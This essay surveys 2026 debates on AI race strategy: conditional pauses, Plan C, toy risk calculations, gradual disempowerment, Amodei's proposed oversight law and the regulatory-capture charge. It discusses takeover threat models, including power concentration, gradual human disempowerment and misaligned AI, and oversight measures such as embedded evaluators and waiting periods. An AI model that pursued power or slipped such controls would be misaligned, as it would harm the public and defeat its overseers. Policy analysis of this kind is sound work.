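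In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving says Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. Irving proposes that a lab stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments, while its staff move to alignment and products. The lab would resume if other labs didn't follow. It would define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors.

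A lab could instead promise to pause if others do, which sounds safer because the lab concedes nothing up front. Irving objects that such a promise is not necessarily easier to get from a company. To keep it, managers would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals were doing and why, which companies rarely do. Irving's plan has the same difficulty when the lab must decide whether enough others have joined. But by then the lab has already paused, which gives other labs something more definite to respond to than a promise.

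Buterin replies to Alexander with ideas that Alexander made popular. Alexander once called logical debate an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for anyone. Buterin thinks racing, like violence, works equally well for anyone. He also applies a version of the golden rule, that people should act in ways that would improve the world if everyone did the same. If every lab raced because it considered itself the most responsible, no lab would have much of a lead. He suggests that in many conflicts both sides have good reason to think they are right. He blames Plan C on a "small-coalition" mentality among AI thinkers in the San Francisco area.

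Alexander answered that he also favours bargains that benefit everyone, but that the better side has no duty to surrender when bargaining fails. He compared Plan C to voting for the less bad of two political parties, and to supplying arms to Ukraine despite thinking war is evil. He also wouldn't want a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) offers different comparisons. In one, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the Mexican government, and a militia plans to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the militia or arrest its members too.

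These comparisons differ on whether the better side's success is itself dangerous. Ukraine would not endanger humanity by winning, and a country can own nuclear weapons for decades without using them, but Plan C ends with the release of a superintelligence. Alexander's comparisons fit better if a careful lab would probably release it safely, and Pace's fit better if the release would probably be a catastrophe whoever did it.

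### The premises behind the disagreement

A rough calculation separates the assumptions. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5% if there is a general pause, 30% if a careful lab leads the race and 50% if a careless one does. If the careful lab keeps racing, a general pause has a 10% chance. The overall risk is then:

0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 30% = 27.5%

If the careful lab stops permanently and the chance of a general pause is then g, the risk becomes g × 5% + (1 − g) × 50%. That is lower than 27.5% only if g is above 50%, so one lab's decision would have to make a general pause five times as likely.

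Under Irving's conditional pause, the lab resumes if the others keep racing. Suppose that in that case the lost time raises the risk from 30% to 33%, which is 15% of the way from the careful lab's level to the careless lab's. For the pause to lower the overall risk, g now only has to be above 20%. The table repeats the calculation for less optimistic views of the careful lab.

| Risk if the careful lab leads | Chance of a general pause needed to justify a permanent stop | Chance needed to justify a conditional pause |
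|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 20% |
| 40% | 30% | 14% |
| 48% | 14% | 11% |

Someone who thinks careful labs are much safer than careless ones will side with Alexander unless stopping is extremely persuasive to other labs, but anyone who thinks alignment will almost certainly fail in a race has little to lose by stopping. The numbers are invented, but a conditional pause does better than a permanent stop in every row, and only a very fragile lead would reverse that.

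Buterin disputes the table's assumption that people can tell which lab is the careful one, since every lab has a reason to present itself that way. The 30% would also have to include the chance that a lab aligns its AI and then keeps the power it gains. Alexander and his critics mostly argue about how much a careful leader would reduce the risk, whereas Buterin doubts that anyone should be trusted to appoint one.

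### A break-even test

The many-actors model used for pandemics, with N possible attackers, a yearly attempt rate p and a success rate s, makes it possible to compare a single leader with widely shared AI. Let c be the yearly chance that a single leader causes a catastrophe, by mistake or by abusing its power. Distribution is safer if:

1 − (1 − ps)^N < c

Solving for s gives the highest success rate at which distribution is still safer:

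s < (1 − (1 − c)^(1/N)) / p

With 1,000 actors, c = 10% and the table's fixed attempt rate of 0.1%, the share of attacks that succeed must stay below about 10.5%.

| Possible attackers | c = 1% | c = 10% | c = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 10.5% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 0.10% | 1.1% | 3.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.36% |

A person who distrusts the leader can accept fairly weak defences if few people are able to attack. If AI gives 100,000 people that ability, even a 30% chance each year that the leader will abuse power justifies distributing that power only if defences stop more than 99.6% of attempts. Good defences might achieve that against software attacks, but nobody has shown anything similar for engineered pandemics.

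Nobody knows the value of c. In Saeri and colleagues' survey, specialists put the chance of a catastrophe from power centralisation at 11% even with sensible precautions, but that estimate covers five years and does not assume that one actor already leads.

The test also leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- **Time.** If the leader faces one dangerous decision with a 10% risk, while attackers try every year for a decade, the threshold in the main example falls from 10.5% to about 1.1%.
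- **Leaks.** A leader may not keep AI from everyone else. If 100 of the 1,000 attackers get it anyway, the leader's world also has attacks, and the threshold rises to about 11.7%.
- **Severity.** The test treats all catastrophes as equal. A world that loses a million people can recover, but a dictatorship with obedient machines might last forever. Extinction from a leader's misaligned AI would be permanent too.
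- **Changing defences.** A leader could use the delay to build defences and then share AI, as Plan C's supporters hope, or it could use the lack of defences as a reason never to share.
- **Divided authority.** The test compares one ruler with a crowd, and ignores independent keyholders, who are much harder to capture together.

It also covers only disasters that somebody causes through an attack, a mistake or an abuse of power, but people might lose control of the future without any of these.

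### When nobody seizes power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a catastrophe with no malicious actor. Like *The Intelligence Curse*, it starts from the worry that institutions will stop serving people they no longer need. It extends that worry to culture, because ideas have so far survived only if people repeated them.

When people lose influence in one area, they lose it in others too. Companies that earn their money from AI can lobby for laws that favour AI, and AI-made media can persuade voters that the laws are good. Each step may make sense to whoever takes it. Even rulers and owners can lose influence. A chief executive who insists on understanding every decision may lose the market to a competitor who lets AI act without approval.

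Suppose companies run entirely by AI have 1% of a market, and the ratio of their sales to everyone else's rises by 10% a year. They reach half the market after 48 years. If the ratio rises by 50% a year, it takes 11 years, and if it doubles every year, less than seven. This could happen without any company being forced out by law or violence, and with an open model available to every company.

Spreading access to AI therefore doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse, since it adds competitors. Better vaccines and computer security don't help much either, because nobody is attacking. Human augmentation addresses the problem more directly for as long as it works, though even people who own their AI may hand over more and more decisions to it.

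Among the distributed proposals, only those that bind all competitors at once address gradual disempowerment. Laws can reserve certain decisions for humans. Legislatures and courts can have their own AI, and citizens can hold shares in the AI economy whether or not they have a job. A hardware pause controlled by several keyholders could give people more time, but the keyholders might never use it, because a slow loss of influence has no single moment that looks like an emergency. Kulveit and colleagues also want researchers to measure how much influence people still have, which would at least give the keyholders a measure to monitor.

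A single leader could end the competition more easily than any of these measures. But everyone else's influence would then depend on what that leader wanted, so this solves the problem only for the leader. Those who reject a single leader still need a way to make rivals follow common rules.

### Slowing every lab by law

Dario Amodei proposes to do that with legislation. He has tried to reconcile leading the race with making it safer through what he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he says, the companies become much more interested in those practices.

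Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example pushes others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. Mowshowitz doubts that staying in front is worth it, since Amodei concedes that a company can also set an example from second place.

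Amodei now thinks example is not enough. His outline for a federal law has five parts:

- Labs assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models.
- Outside evaluators work inside labs, with roughly the access an employee has.
- A much more capable model cannot help improve later models for the first 60 to 90 days, and an agency can extend the wait.
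- The government can block training or deployment when a model's capabilities have outgrown the lab's safety and security, under a process that prevents secret or arbitrary decisions.

This plan gives a government considerable power, but makes labs answer to outsiders as well as to their own leaders. It does not choose who should lead AI development. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators and has promised to try a 14-day waiting period.

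Lifland supports most of the plan but estimates that the waiting periods would gain little time. The table gives his median estimates, which are very uncertain. He assumes that a lab applies the wait throughout the period of rapid progress.

| Wait before a new model can help build the next | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
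| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

Two months would help with software patches but not with most biological defences. Anthropic is also delaying one large training run by six weeks. Using a model, Lifland estimates that this will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues.

He would rather cap the computing power that labs use for AI research, because officials can't yet reliably judge whether a model's safety measures match its capabilities. He also wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, to show China it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, American labs would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. This plan applies Irving's conditional pause to a country, and its last resort looks much like Plan C.

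Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he thinks the benefits are too great to give up. He also thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, but that today's models are worth taking the time to study. Some supporters of a pause would start it later still, once AI can do much of the safety research itself. That would make each month of the pause more valuable, but leave less room for error about when to begin.

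### The risk of a pause that never ends

A worldwide pause could also concentrate power. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Nora Belrose argues that the global institutions needed to enforce a pause would make permanent tyranny unacceptably likely. This is the same dilemma Bostrom raises about the vulnerable world, and it applies to Alexander's first choice as much as to his fallback.

Katja Grace, in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), thinks people worry far too much about stopping AI for too long. She compares them to someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, she expects later generations to remember that and resume developing it.

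Her argument works well against the fear that a pause would last by accident, but less well against a regime that keeps the pause for everyone else while building AI for itself. Buterin's hardware pause is designed to prevent this, since it cannot exempt a favoured user's chips. A fixed end date would also help, because the pause would then continue only if the keyholders publicly agreed to extend it.

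### The charge of regulatory capture

Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself, often by making things harder for new competitors, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

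Dave Karpf, a critic of the industry, makes a related complaint in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). He agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race, had just made a profit two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies that experts without ties to the big companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, which Grace helped to run, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Many executives who now give these warnings did so before they had AI companies to promote.

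This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but sincere people can still propose rules that favour them. A compliance cost of $50 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue from a lab earning $50 billion and half from a lab earning $100 million. Testing and licensing could therefore protect the largest labs whatever their motives.

Other parts of Amodei's plan would do the opposite. A waiting period would hurt the leading lab most, because competitors can catch up while its best model is unavailable for research. He also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he opposes letting companies use compliance with a federal law as a defence against lawsuits. A company looking mainly for protection would probably ask for limits on state laws and for that legal defence.

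Congress could reduce the remaining risk of capture by exempting less capable models, paying for small labs' tests and barring evaluators from taking jobs at the labs they inspect. It may soon have the chance, because Democrats want to act on AI and take control of both houses in January 2027. But Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks the White House may resist.
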